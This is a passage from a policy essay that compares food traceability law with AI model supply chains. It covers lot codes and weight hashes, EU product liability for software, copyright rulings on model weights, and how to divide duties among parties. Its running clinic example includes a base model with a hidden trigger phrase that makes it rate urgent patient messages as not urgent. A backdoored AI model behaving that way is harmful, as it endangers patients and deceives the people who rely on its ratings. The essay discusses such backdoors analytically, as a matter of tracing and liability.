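Many firms were breaking the rules. Of 118 that had to keep records, 70 could not provide all the required contact details, and a quarter of the managers who answered the question had never heard of the requirement. But even a firm that obeyed the law could leave gaps in the tracing records. Only manufacturers, processors and packers had to record lot numbers, which identify a production batch, and only if the numbers existed. One ice maker did not divide its output into lots, so it had nothing to record. None of the 21 retailers the staff interviewed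 kept lot information, and 30 of the 44 distributors, wholesalers and storage firms did not keep it either.

The sample was small and the staff chose the foods deliberately, so one in eight is not an estimate for American food in general. But a real outbreak had exposed the same weaknesses a few months earlier. In 2008 a rare strain of salmonella sickened more than 1,400 people, and federal agencies first warned the public about tomatoes. Packers had sorted and mixed tomatoes from different farms, and many firms kept their records on paper. Investigators spent weeks tracing the tomatoes without finding a common farm. This suggested that tomatoes might be the wrong food, but the records were so poor that investigators could not easily tell whether they had the wrong food or had just failed to trace it. They eventually found the strain on peppers from Mexico. Levinson, the inspector general,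 mentioned the peppers when he gave Congress the results of the 40-product test.

### The Food Traceability Rule

Congress ordered better records for high-risk foods in the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011. The FDA missed its deadlines, two advocacy groups sued, and the agency published the Food Traceability Rule in November 2022.

The rule covers only foods on a list, which the FDA drew up by scoring foods on factors such as past outbreaks, the likelihood of contamination and the severity of the illness. The list includes leafy greens, tomatoes, melons, soft cheeses, shell eggs, nut butters and much seafood. The rule also covers foods that contain a listed ingredient if the ingredient is still in its listed form, like the lettuce in a bagged salad.

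Firms must record prescribed data, such as dates, places and quantities, at seven "critical tracking events". These are harvesting, cooling, initial packing, the first receipt of fish on land, shipping, receiving and transformation. FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* defines transformation to include mixing, repacking and relabelling as well as manufacturing.

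The most important item in these records is the traceability lot code. For example, two packers might give their batches of lettuce the codes P1 and P2. If a processor shreds the two batches together, that is a transformation, so it must assign a new code, S7, and record that S7 came from P1 and P2. A distributor then ships the bags to a restaurant. Neither the distributor nor the restaurant has transformed the lettuce, so they must not assign a new code, and both must record S7 and who assigned it.

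If the restaurant's customers fall ill, investigators can go directly from its records to the processor, and from there to both packers. Under the older rule they would have needed the distributor's records first, which might have shown only that the distributor bought lettuce from several processors that week. The lot code adds to the one-step record by letting investigators trace food past a firm's immediate neighbours, even though each firm still knows little about the chain.

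Firms must give the FDA their records within 24 hours of a request, or within a reasonable time the agency agrees to. In an outbreak, most must supply a sortable spreadsheet. The FDA estimated that the rule would cover more than 323,000 American businesses with about 484,100 establishments. The rule exempts the smallest businesses. The FDA estimates that 63% of produce farms are exempt, but they account for only 1% of covered produce sales.

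### Postponement and the argument over lot codes

Firms were due to comply by 20 January 2026, but in March 2025 the FDA said it would give them another 30 months, until 20 July 2028. Firms had struggled to get accurate data from their suppliers, and even the few that were nearly ready depended on others that were not. In November 2025 Congress barred the FDA from spending that year's funds on enforcing the rule before the new date. It also told the agency to look for "additional flexibilities" in the lot-tracking requirement.

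That instruction may matter more than the delay. In *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11*, Marler (2026), a lawyer who represents victims of food poisoning, argues that only the rule's lot code makes tracing faster, and that an FDA told to be flexible about it will keep the paperwork and lose the benefit. The current stopgap funding law expires on 11 December 2026, and its replacement may or may not repeat the section. A Senate committee has told the FDA it wants full enforcement by July 2028, while a House committee has asked for four pilot projects to test whether investigators can manage without lot codes from restaurants, shops and warehouses.

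Warehouses have the strongest practical objection. The FDA's *Identifying Additional Flexibilities for Satisfying the Food Traceability Rule's Lot-Level Tracking Requirement*, a discussion paper from May 2026, explains that a pallet may arrive with several lots on it, and that lots mix further when workers refill the shelves they pick orders from. Some warehouses say they would have to scan every case. FMI (2026), the food industry's trade association, calls the burden immense and the health benefit small, and expects the cost to be prohibitive for many smaller firms. It also argues that the rule violates the 2011 act, which forbids the FDA to require tracking "to the case level". The rule's text does not mention cases, but a warehouse that mixes lots may be unable to comply without tracking each case.

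One proposed compromise would let a warehouse list a few lots that might be in a delivery instead of the exact one. Suppose that a warehouse has handled 30 lots, one of them contaminated, and that each restaurant's record lists three possible lots, including the right one. If customers of only one restaurant fall ill, investigators have three suspects. If customers of two restaurants fall ill, they look for lots that appear on both lists. Were the wrong entries random, the chance that an innocent lot also appeared on both would be

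1 − (27 × 26)/(29 × 28) ≈ 0.14

With a third restaurant the chance would be about 1%. In a real warehouse the same neighbouring lots would tend to mix in every delivery, so the lists would overlap more than this. Still, a short list probably makes tracing only a little harder in a large outbreak but a good deal harder in a small one. It also widens recalls, because the warehouse must withdraw every lot it cannot rule out.

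According to Beach (2026), in *FDA meeting seeks to gather input on exemptions from Food Traceability Rule*, the FDA plans further relief for small businesses through guidance exempting certain restaurants and other firms with annual revenue between $250,000 and $1 million.

### The lettuce outbreak of 2026

Six months after the rule's original deadline, an outbreak tested the old system. Cyclospora, a parasite that causes severe diarrhoea, reached the United States on iceberg lettuce from Mexico. FDA's *Investigation of Multistate Outbreak of Cyclospora Illnesses* (2026) counts 12,883 confirmed illnesses in 21 states, 570 people in hospital and two deaths. The Congressional Research Service reports about a fifth as many illnesses for the 50-odd outbreaks the FDA investigated between 2024 and early 2026.

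Investigators found the supplier much as they do in the simulated outbreak. Michigan officials studied the meals of 190 patients who had eaten at Taco Bell, and 90% of those they interviewed had eaten iceberg lettuce. Records from the restaurants led to one company, Taylor Farms de Mexico, which began a recall on 17 July.

In *Tracing a Monumental Food Safety Failure*, written for the Consumer Federation of America, Gremillion (2026) blames the postponement for part of the delay. He says that Taco Bell took nearly two weeks to hand over its records and that Taylor Farms took nearly a week to identify the farms. Under the rule, both would have had 24 hours. The recalled lettuce went out between 29 June and 16 July. If faster records had brought the recall forward by 12 days, it would have come a third of the way through that period.

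That is the most favourable assumption, since investigators may have had other work to finish while they waited. CIDRAP News' *A difficult-to-trace parasite, messaging missteps contribute to summer of overwhelming Cyclospora outbreaks* points to other causes. The parasite itself causes a delay, and the FDA says officials can need six weeks to decide whether a patient belongs to an outbreak. Federal health officials also issued their first alert about ten weeks after the first cases.

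Tracing forward was also incomplete. Four weeks after the recall, the FDA had confirmed deliveries to 31 states but could say only that the lettuce might also have reached six others, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico.

Beach (2026) reports in *Coalition wants Congress to rescind delay of food traceability rule* that a group of food safety and consumer organisations asked Congress in August to end the ban on enforcement. The Institute of Food Technologists, which ran the FDA's early tracing trials, takes a milder view. In *Cyclospora and the future of food safety*, it wants firms to use the extra time to build their systems instead of waiting.

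### Whether tracing makes people safer

Nobody has been able to measure the rule's effect on illness, because no firm has had to follow it yet. Congress asked for an official evaluation of the rule's costs and benefits after it takes effect.

The existing evidence is about how quickly food can be traced. In a trial that Walmart ran with IBM, staff needed almost seven days to trace a packet of sliced mangoes to its farm by the usual methods, and about two seconds with shared digital records. The hard part is getting every firm in the chain to enter its data, and in this trial they had already done so. The FDA's trials, involving more than 100 organisations, found that many commercial systems could already support some tracing, but firms described the same things in different ways and kept records in different forms.

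Fast tracing helps only while the contaminated food is still on sale or in people's kitchens. Most of the people who fell ill in the lettuce outbreak did so before the recall.

The possible savings are large but spread over many firms. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that an E. coli outbreak in romaine lettuce cost $276–343 million, mainly in unsold food and lost income. If the rule saved that much every year, the benefit would be about $570 to $710 for each establishment it covers. A large supermarket could probably keep the records for that amount, but a warehouse that had to scan every case probably could not. To justify the rule's cost, the benefit would have to include avoided illnesses as well as avoided business losses.

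### The same records for a model

Several parts of the food rule translate directly to the clinic's chain. The natural lot code is the hash of the weights file.

| Food rule | Equivalent for models | In the clinic's chain |
|---|---|---|
| Initial packing, with the first lot code | Releasing a base model, with its hash | The base developer publishes hash A |
| Transformation, with a new code linked to the old ones | Fine-tuning, merging or compressing | The team publishes hash B and records that it came from A and its medical data |
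| Shipping and receiving | Downloading a model or selling access to it | The vendor records B, its source and its customer; the clinic records the vendor |
| Records within 24 hours | The same | Each party gives an investigator its own entries |
| Recall | Notice to everyone downstream | The team reports wrong dosages to the vendor, which tells the clinic |

These records could help even with the hidden behaviour. If a second clinic, using a different vendor and a different fine-tune, also found urgent messages rated as not urgent, investigators could trace both systems back to base model A and warn everyone who had built on it, even before anybody knew the trigger phrase. But somebody must first notice the harm and suspect the software, and a badly rated message is easier to miss than 1,600 people with the same parasite.

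A hash also avoids the warehouses' problem of lost labels and mixed pallets, because it comes from the file itself and files on a server stay separate. A vendor can calculate it in seconds. However, every altered copy has a new hash. If a stranger compresses the team's model and uploads the copy without naming the original, nobody can trace it back without comparing the weights.

The food rule has a useful provision for food from suppliers who keep no records. A processor or distributor that receives listed food from an exempt farm must assign a lot code if the food has none. A similar rule could require the vendor to record the hash of whatever it downloaded, the page it came from and the date, even if the team had recorded nothing. The vendor could do this alone in a few minutes.

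The exemption for small food producers would work poorly for AI models. A farm with few sales can make only a limited number of people sick, but a two-person team can publish a fine-tuned model that thousands of firms download. An exemption for models would have to depend on how widely people use a model, or what they use it for, not on the publisher's revenue.

Training data is more like flour. A base developer can list its sources, as the storage firm listed its farms, but cannot say which document led to a particular answer. The 2011 act allows simpler, one-step records for some raw crops that firms mix together, and lawmakers could allow something similar for a base model's training text. The team's 40,000 questions and answers are closer to a bagged salad, and the team could label each source.

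### Where the comparison fails

A food company knows which businesses it delivered to, but the team knows only how many times people downloaded its model, and anyone with the file can copy it without telling the team. Removing the model from the hub would stop new downloads but leave existing copies working. A model also doesn't spoil, whereas the recalled lettuce passed its best-by date within weeks, so any remaining bags were dangerous for only a short time.

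Shops have a similar problem because they do not know who bought each bag of salad, so they rely on public notices and on customers who check the label. A hub could publish the hashes of withdrawn models, and a rule could require vendors to check their own models against the list regularly. The check would have to include each model's ancestors, because a fine-tune has a different hash from its base model. A hub could also send the warning to accounts that had downloaded the file. Hugging Face already lets publishers require users to share their contact details before a download, though a person who wants to stay anonymous can get a copy elsewhere.

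Distillation is harder to record this way because the student's developer receives text rather than a file of weights, so the student's hash has no link to the teacher's. If the developer bought the teacher's answers, both sides could record the sale and count the answers as an ingredient. That would cover honest buyers, but it would miss a developer who collected the answers from public websites, perhaps without realising that a model had written them, and then passed on a flaw from a model it had never heard of.

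## Who pays when something goes wrong

Good records could show investigators where a wrong dosage came from, but a patient who has taken that dose also needs someone to pay for the injury. Under the duties described so far, a firm mostly faces penalties for failing to ask a question or write down an answer. Under product liability law, by contrast, a firm whose defective toaster starts a fire must pay for the damage even if it tested its toasters carefully and did not know about the defect.

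EU countries have had strict liability of this kind since 1985, though lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, settles the question by listing software as a product. It covers products that first reach the EU market from 9 December 2026. (The original wording began a day later and would have left products launched on 9 December under neither directive, until a correction in May 2026 closed the gap.)

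Each country has to write the directive into its own law. Germany's parliament did so in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, press release, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). A directive does not normally bind private firms until it is written into national law, so an injured Austrian might have to rely on the old rules for a while.

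### What the injured person must prove

The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless or knew of the defect. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public has a right to expect or the law requires. The court considers how people could foreseeably use the product, who its users are, and whether it can keep learning after it is sold.

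The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024, the text just before signature) opens with recitals, paragraphs that explain the rules and guide courts in reading them. The recitals count software as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it online, and they treat companies that develop AI systems as manufacturers. A manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect, so a line under each of the assistant's answers telling patients to consult a doctor would not make a dangerous dosage safe.

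However, the recitals exclude information, so nobody is liable under the directive for the content of an e-book. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old directive in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours when the author meant minutes. An argument by the clinic's vendor that a wrong dosage is also just bad information looks weak, because the assistant composes its own answers and the recitals name AI systems as products that can cause damage when they run. The argument would be stronger if the assistant had repeated a forum post word for word.

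### Manufacturers, component makers and modifiers

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product or puts their name on it. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the finished product defective. The injured person can claim the whole sum from any liable firm, and the firms then divide the cost among themselves. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative is also liable.

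Someone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially becomes a manufacturer too. Where product safety law sets no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. The directive doesn't measure modifications by computing power, unlike the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, so a small fine-tune that turns a general model into a medical one could meet this test. However, the base developer's ban on medical use could count against this, because it suggests that the developer had foreseen the change.

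Someone who modifies a product can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part they did not affect. This defence suits a refurbished washing machine with its original motor, but fine-tuning may change every weight in a model a little, so a fine-tuner could hardly point to an untouched part. The fine-tuner would do better to show that the base model already had the same fault.

A distributor, such as a shop, is liable only if the injured person cannot identify a manufacturer or other liable firm in the EU, and the distributor does not name one, or name its own supplier, within a month of being asked. This gives distributors a reason to keep the same one-step record that food law requires. The rule also covers some online marketplaces where consumers buy from traders, but a model hub that offers free downloads probably isn't one.

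### Free software and the firm that builds it in

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Uploading such software to a public repository doesn't count as putting it on the market unless the upload is part of a business. Charging for the software makes the supply commercial. So does asking for personal data in return, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software.

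If the clinic's team made its fine-tune as a hobby, the team is exempt. If it published the fine-tune to advertise its consulting work, a court might well decide otherwise, because the recitals treat free samples from a business as commercial. The base developer has a weaker case for exemption. Companies often publish weights to win customers for paid services, and the ban on medical use may disqualify the developer's licence from this exemption, as it may from the AI Act's exemption for open-source models.

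A manufacturer that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, even though the exemption protects the volunteers who wrote it. A manufacturer that builds a free AI model into its product therefore takes on the legal risk of everything inside that model.

Small software makers can get similar protection even when they charge for their software. A manufacturer that pays a victim can normally recover some of the money from the maker of the faulty component. But if that maker is a small enterprise, which under EU rules has fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or assets, the two firms may agree in advance that the manufacturer will not seek this money. The agreement doesn't affect the patient's claim, since no contract can limit what a liable firm owes to the injured person, but it removes one reason for the small firm to check its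 data.

### The patient and the wrong dosage

Suppose the vendor launches the assistant in January 2027 in a country that has applied the directive. A patient who has missed a dose of a blood-thinning medicine asks how much to take. The assistant gives one of the wrong figures from the team's data, and the patient has a serious bleed that costs him €200,000 in care and lost earnings.

He has the conversation saved on his phone, and any pharmacist can testify that the dosage was dangerous, so he may need little help proving his claim. If he does need help, he can show that the claim is plausible and ask the court to order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. The vendor may have to compile new documents, though the court can protect its trade secrets. If the vendor doesn't comply, the court presumes that the assistant was defective.

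The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. One example of a broken rule, given in the recitals, is a product that lacks the logging equipment the law requires. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the injury, without explaining how the model works. The vendor can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

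The vendor has to disclose only evidence it has. If it never asked the team where the dosage figures came from, it has no record of that to hand over and isn't withholding evidence. The directive also leaves it to national law whether a court can order someone outside the case, such as the team, to produce evidence. These limits matter less than they would in a negligence case, because the patient has to show that the dosage was dangerous, not where it came from.

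The vendor would almost certainly have to pay. It would owe the full amount even if a nurse at the clinic should have noticed the mistake, though it might recover part of the money from the clinic under national law. A court could reduce the patient's compensation if he had been careless himself.

| Party | Liability for the wrong dosage | Liability for the hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Not under the directive, unless it put its own name on the assistant; possibly for negligence under national law | The same, but negligence would be very hard to show |
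| Vendor | Yes | Yes, unless it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect |
| Team | Only if it supplied the fine-tune commercially | The same, but it could argue that the fault was already in the base model |
| Base developer | Probably not, because the error came later | Yes if it supplied the model commercially, with the same defence as the vendor |

A manufacturer can use the defence for undiscoverable defects only if the state of scientific and technical knowledge, while the product was under its control, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so a vendor's own ignorance is no defence. A vendor could make a good case that a trigger phrase hidden among 10^15 possibilities was undiscoverable. But if a search of the base developer's training data would have exposed the trigger, the defect was discoverable, and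 the vendor might have to pay for a defect it could not have found itself. Countries may keep existing laws that exclude this defence, or exclude it for particular types of product if they can justify doing so.

### Losses the directive leaves out

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and for the destruction of data that they don't use for work. National law cannot cap the total. It also cannot make victims bear the first part of a property loss, since the new directive dropped the old €500 threshold. Claims generally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

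It doesn't cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy, and companies cannot claim under it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) illustrates the gap with AI agents that spend money for their users. A firm that sells such an agent under its own brand is liable if the agent injures somebody, but not if the agent loses the customer's money. JPMorgan's terms make the client bear losses caused by the bank's agent. If the clinic had to close for a week after the patient's injury, it would have to recover the lost income under its contract with the vendor.

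Other claims depend on national law, which usually requires fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist parties in the European Parliament split this October over reviving it. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. The centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. That is true of safety requirements, but the act gives injured people no right to compensation.

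### Whether holding a model can infringe copyright

A firm can infringe copyright by having a copy, even if it hurts no one. So a vendor that downloads a model trained on other people's books or photographs needs to know whether the file counts as a copy of them. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich gave different answers a week apart.

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. Getty dropped its claim about training after accepting that there was no evidence of training in the UK. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, the main copyright question left was secondary infringement, which means importing, possessing or dealing in an article that the party knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. A firm that had not trained the model itself could face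 such a claim.

*High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) explains that the judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an intangible thing can be an "article", so the rule could apply to a downloaded file. But she decided that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because the trained model did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures, according to the law firm Ward Hadaway. An article on Mondaq points out that a different model could still infringe if a claimant showed that it contained copies.

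In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known authors. ChatGPT had repeated large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests. The court concluded that the models contained the lyrics and that this memorisation was itself a reproduction under copyright law. HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court ordered OpenAI not to store the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that GEMA also won its claims for information and damages.

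The evidence explains part of the difference. The German law firm Grünecker notes in *AI and Copyright Law* that Getty apparently could not show nearly identical copies in Stable Diffusion's output, whereas GEMA could show the lyrics on screen.

Neither judgment was final. Judge Smith let Getty appeal in December 2025 because the issue had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" (quoted in Tobitt, 2025), and Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending. OpenAI's appeal was still open in July 2026, when the Munich court also ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno over six songs. The Suno ruling isn't final either, and the amount of any damages is undecided, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de.

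If the Munich reasoning stands, a German vendor that keeps a model with memorised lyrics on its server is making a copy, even though it didn't train the model. The law firm Härting warns that companies using such systems can face injunctions and claims for damages. Under German law, damages require at least negligence, but an injunction doesn't depend on fault, so the vendor might have to stop using the model however careful it had been. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests filters, licences and retraining as remedies for developers. A vendor could add a filter, which would stop the model from repeating the lyrics but leave the copy in the weights. It probably couldn't afford licences or retraining.

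Getty's appeal could expose downstream firms to wider liability. Getty argues that an article can be an infringing copy even if it contains no copy of the work. Its reasoning, as *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) explains, is that making the weights would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in the UK. On that view, a British vendor's liability would depend on how someone else had trained the model, which the vendor cannot tell from the model file, and on what the vendor had reason to believe. A vendor that found Getty's website in the developer's published summary of training data would be in a worse legal position than one that had never read the summary.

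### What the Anthropic settlement paid for

The largest payment so far over training data came from a developer, Anthropic. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its Claude models was fair use, an American exception to copyright. But he held that downloading millions of pirated books to build a permanent library was not. In September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but not the models.

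Anthropic's customers paid nothing, because the claim concerned the downloading and they had not downloaded anything. The settlement therefore supports the narrow conclusion that when a developer obtains its data wrongfully, American law can make the party that knew the facts pay, provided it has the money. Anthropic had raised $13 billion that month. A court could have reached the same judgment against a two-person team with a similar library, but the authors would have collected almost nothing.

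### Contracts that move the risk

Firms can also agree on who will bear a loss. A warranty is a promise that a statement is true, for example that a supplier had the right to use its data, and the buyer can claim damages if it is false. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's costs if a certain kind of claim arises.

The large developers indemnify paying customers against some copyright claims. Under its commercial terms as of mid-2025, Anthropic defends customers against claims that its service (including the data it trained its models on) or the output infringes intellectual property. This doesn't cover claims that arise from the customer's own changes, from combining the service with other companies' technology, or from material the customer supplied. OpenAI's business terms from the same year include a similar indemnity and exclusions. They also exclude claims about output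 if the customer had no right to use the files it fine-tuned the model with.

These exclusions generally apply only to the extent that the customer's change caused the claim. A customer that fine-tunes a hosted model on its own documents could still be covered if the disputed text came from the developer's data. The two sides would then have to establish whose data the text came from, which would be difficult without records from both. The indemnities cover intellectual property claims, so they would not help a vendor whose product gave a patient the wrong dosage.

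Publishers of open weights promise much less. Apache 2.0, the licence the clinic's team chose, provides the work "as is", without even a warranty that it doesn't infringe other people's rights. Anyone who passes the work on may add a warranty, but only at their own risk. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence reverses the commercial terms by requiring the user to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from the user's use or distribution of the model.

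In the clinic's chain, the vendor therefore has no promise from the team. If the base developer sued the vendor for breaking the ban on medical use, the vendor could complain that the team had mislabelled the fine-tune, but the team had disclaimed every warranty. The clinic can bargain because it is paying. It could insist that the vendor indemnify it against patients' claims and disputes over the model's licence, which would give the vendor a reason to read that licence before signing.

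### Whether liability makes firms look

The case for strict liability rests partly on fairness. The recitals call it the only adequate way to share the risks of modern production fairly. Its supporters also argue that it makes firms seek information, because a firm that must pay for a defect whether or not it knew about it will look for the defect whenever looking costs less than the harm it would prevent.

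Suppose the vendor faces a 30% chance of one €200,000 claim over a wrong dosage, an expected cost of €60,000. A pharmacist's review would cost €20,000 and cut the chance to 5%, reducing the expected cost to €10,000. Under strict liability, the vendor would pay for the review because it saves €50,000 in expected claims. If the vendor were liable only for defects it actually knew about, the review would save it nothing and might make it liable by revealing the errors.

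A negligence rule could produce the same result if the court correctly decided that a reasonable vendor would have hired the pharmacist. But the court would have to work out afterwards which inquiries were worth making, and it might excuse a vendor whose supplier kept no records. Under strict liability, the vendor pays regardless of what records the supplier kept, so if two fine-tunes are equally good, it should prefer the one whose sources it can check.

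This argument works well for the dosages, even if the team is anonymous or penniless, because the vendor can find the errors without help. If the team were liable and had only €5,000, its expected cost would be 30% of that, or €1,500. A review that cut the chance of a claim to 5% would be worth at most €1,250 to it. Making the team liable would therefore achieve little, while making the vendor liable would give the vendor a reason to pay for the pharmacist.

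The argument is much weaker for the hidden behaviour. Suppose the vendor faces a 1% chance of a €1 million claim and can do nothing to reduce that chance. Liability adds €10,000 to its expected costs without producing any information. The vendor can insure itself, raise its price or leave the medical market. The patient is still compensated, but liability then acts as a form of insurance.

If the base developer supplied its model commercially, the vendor could claim against it to recover the cost. A developer that expected such claims would have a reason to search its training data for triggers. If the developer is exempt, bankrupt or beyond the reach of European courts, the vendor is left with the cost, though it could still switch to a developer that offers an indemnity. Large companies are more likely to offer one, so careful small publishers could lose buyers here too.

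Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that strict liability for AI agents would discourage their use if firms had no practical way to manage and insure the risk, and that courts would struggle to trace who was responsible. They propose their own registry system as the remedy, so they have a reason to stress the problem, but their point about insurance also applies to the clinic's vendor. An insurer that could not learn what was in a model would have to guess at a premium, and the directive does not require manufacturers to buy insurance. Without insurance, a small vendor could go bankrupt after one serious injury. The directive allows countries to set up compensation funds for victims in such cases but does not oblige them to.

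Compensation also comes after the harm. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish paying for a harm from halting it, correcting it and preventing it. The vendor could compensate the patient and correct its own copy of the model while other firms kept using the fine-tune with the same wrong dosages. The directive doesn't oblige the vendor to tell those firms, and a vendor worried about further claims might prefer to stay quiet.

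## Ways to divide the duty, tried on one chain

Product liability would make the vendor pay for a wrong dosage, but it would not make the team write down where its figures came from, or make the vendor warn other firms that use the same fine-tune. A legislature that wanted records and warnings as well as compensation could place the duties in several ways. Five simple rules cover most of the choices:

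- Under the deployer rule, the clinic answers for everything in the assistant.
- Under the base-developer rule, the company that trained the base model answers for whatever others make of it.
- Under the one-step rule, each party records what it received, from whom, and what it changed, and passes the record on.
- Under the control-point rule, a few firms that most models pass through check them on everyone's behalf.
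- Under the risk rule, duties are light for ordinary uses and grow with the danger of the use.

Real laws mix these rules, but their effects are easier to see one at a time. In this example, 200 clinics use the assistant, each party makes the checks its rule requires, and a pharmacist's review costs €20,000. The risk rule here treats triage as high-risk and puts the main duties on the vendor, as the AI Act eventually will.

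| Rule | Ban on medical use | Wrong dosages | Hidden behaviour | Main cost | Would a false statement come to light? | What follows from "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Found if the vendor names the base model | Found by each clinic's pharmacist | Missed | €4 million for 200 reviews | Yes about dosages, no about parents or data | The clinic takes the risk or does without |
| Base developer | Developer knows the ban but must find the breach | Missed, unless it tests every fine-tune | Possibly found in the training data | Testing every descendant in every use | No, because outsiders cannot see its data | The developer pays anyway, or stops publishing weights |
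| One step | Found in the team's record | Source recorded, errors missed | Missed until investigators compare cases | An afternoon for the team, minutes for the vendor | Rarely before an accident | A breach only if it concerns the party's own supplier or changes |
| Control point | Flagged by the hub's software | Missed | Possibly found by an audit of the base developer | Small for software checks, large for audits | Yes about parent weights, no about data | The hub labels or refuses the model |
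| Risk | Found by the vendor | Found by the vendor's pharmacist | Missed | €20,000 for one review | Yes about dosages | Acceptable in ordinary uses, a reason to investigate in medicine |

The rules differ most clearly on the dosages. Any party could hire a pharmacist, but only the deployer and risk rules give the job to somebody who knows that patients will ask about medicines. A hub cannot guess what every model is for, and a record can correctly list a forum as the source of the figures without anyone noticing that they are wrong. The deployer rule finds the errors, but the clinics pay for the same review 200 times, when the vendor could do it once for €100 per clinic.

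Only the base developer has a real chance of finding the hidden behaviour, because only it has the training data. A legislature that cares about inherited flaws therefore has to give the base developer some of the duty, even if the vendor has the rest.

### Making one end of the chain answer

NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, quotes support for the deployer rule from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The center wanted regulators to focus on operators because operators make the most important decisions about how an algorithm affects society. In this chain, the clinic decides whether a nurse reads the assistant's ratings before a patient waits another day, and no record from upstream could determine that choice.

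But the clinic does not decide what is in the weights. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto their users, which works badly when the users have no practical control. A large hospital group might make the vendor take the duty back by contract. A single clinic would more likely ask for a written assurance and accept a vague one. Similarly, Blycha and colleagues argue that recording a downstream firm as a system's owner in an ownership register does not in itself make the firm responsible for layers it cannot control.

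The base-developer rule has the opposite fault. NTIA accepts that developers have privileged knowledge and may be best placed to manage certain risks, but it also accepts that some risks appear only in use. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, notes that base developers may lack the data about real users that application developers hold. The base developer in the clinic's chain had no part in collecting the dosages. If it were responsible for them, its safest course would be to stop publishing weights.

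A rule on one end can also change how much work the other end does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this as a game. A base developer builds some safety into a model, a second company adapts the model and adds more, and the two share revenue that rises with the safety of the finished product. In the simplest version,

developer's profit = δ·*r*·*s* − *c*₀·*a*²

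adapter's profit = (1 − δ)·*r*·*s* − *c*₁·(*s* − *a*)²

Here *a* is the safety the developer builds in, *s* is the safety of the finished product, *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and δ is the developer's share of that revenue. The constants *c*₀ and *c*₁ set how quickly each side's costs rise.

Suppose the two companies split the revenue equally, *r* is 4 and both constants are 1. Each company then earns 2 from an extra unit of safety. Adding *x* units costs *x*², which rises at a rate of 2*x*, so each company stops at one unit, where that rate reaches 2. The product's safety is 2, and each company is left with 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. The table shows what happens when a regulator sets a minimum.

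| Legal minimum | Developer builds | Adapter adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.6 for the finished product | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 2.2 for the finished product | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 4.39 | 0 |
| 1.1 for the base model and 2.2 for the finished product | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

If the law sets a minimum safety level of 1.6 for the adapter alone, the developer can put nothing into safety, because the adapter must make up the difference before it can sell the product. The developer earns more, and the product is less safe than it was without the law. A stricter minimum makes the product safer, but meeting it takes all of the adapter's profit. Minimums for both companies make the product safer and leave both better off, because each can count on the other to do its part.

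The effect occurs only if the developer would have built in some safety without a law. In the clinic's chain, the base developer gives its weights away and gets no share of the vendor's revenue, so in the game it would build in no safety with or without a law, and a weak rule on the vendor could not make matters worse. The warning therefore applies mainly to models that companies sell access to. The game also assumes that a regulator can measure safety, which is possible for the dosages but not for the hidden trigger. Still, it gives a reason against regulating the vendor lightly while exempting a paid supplier.

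### What happens to "unknown" in a chain of records

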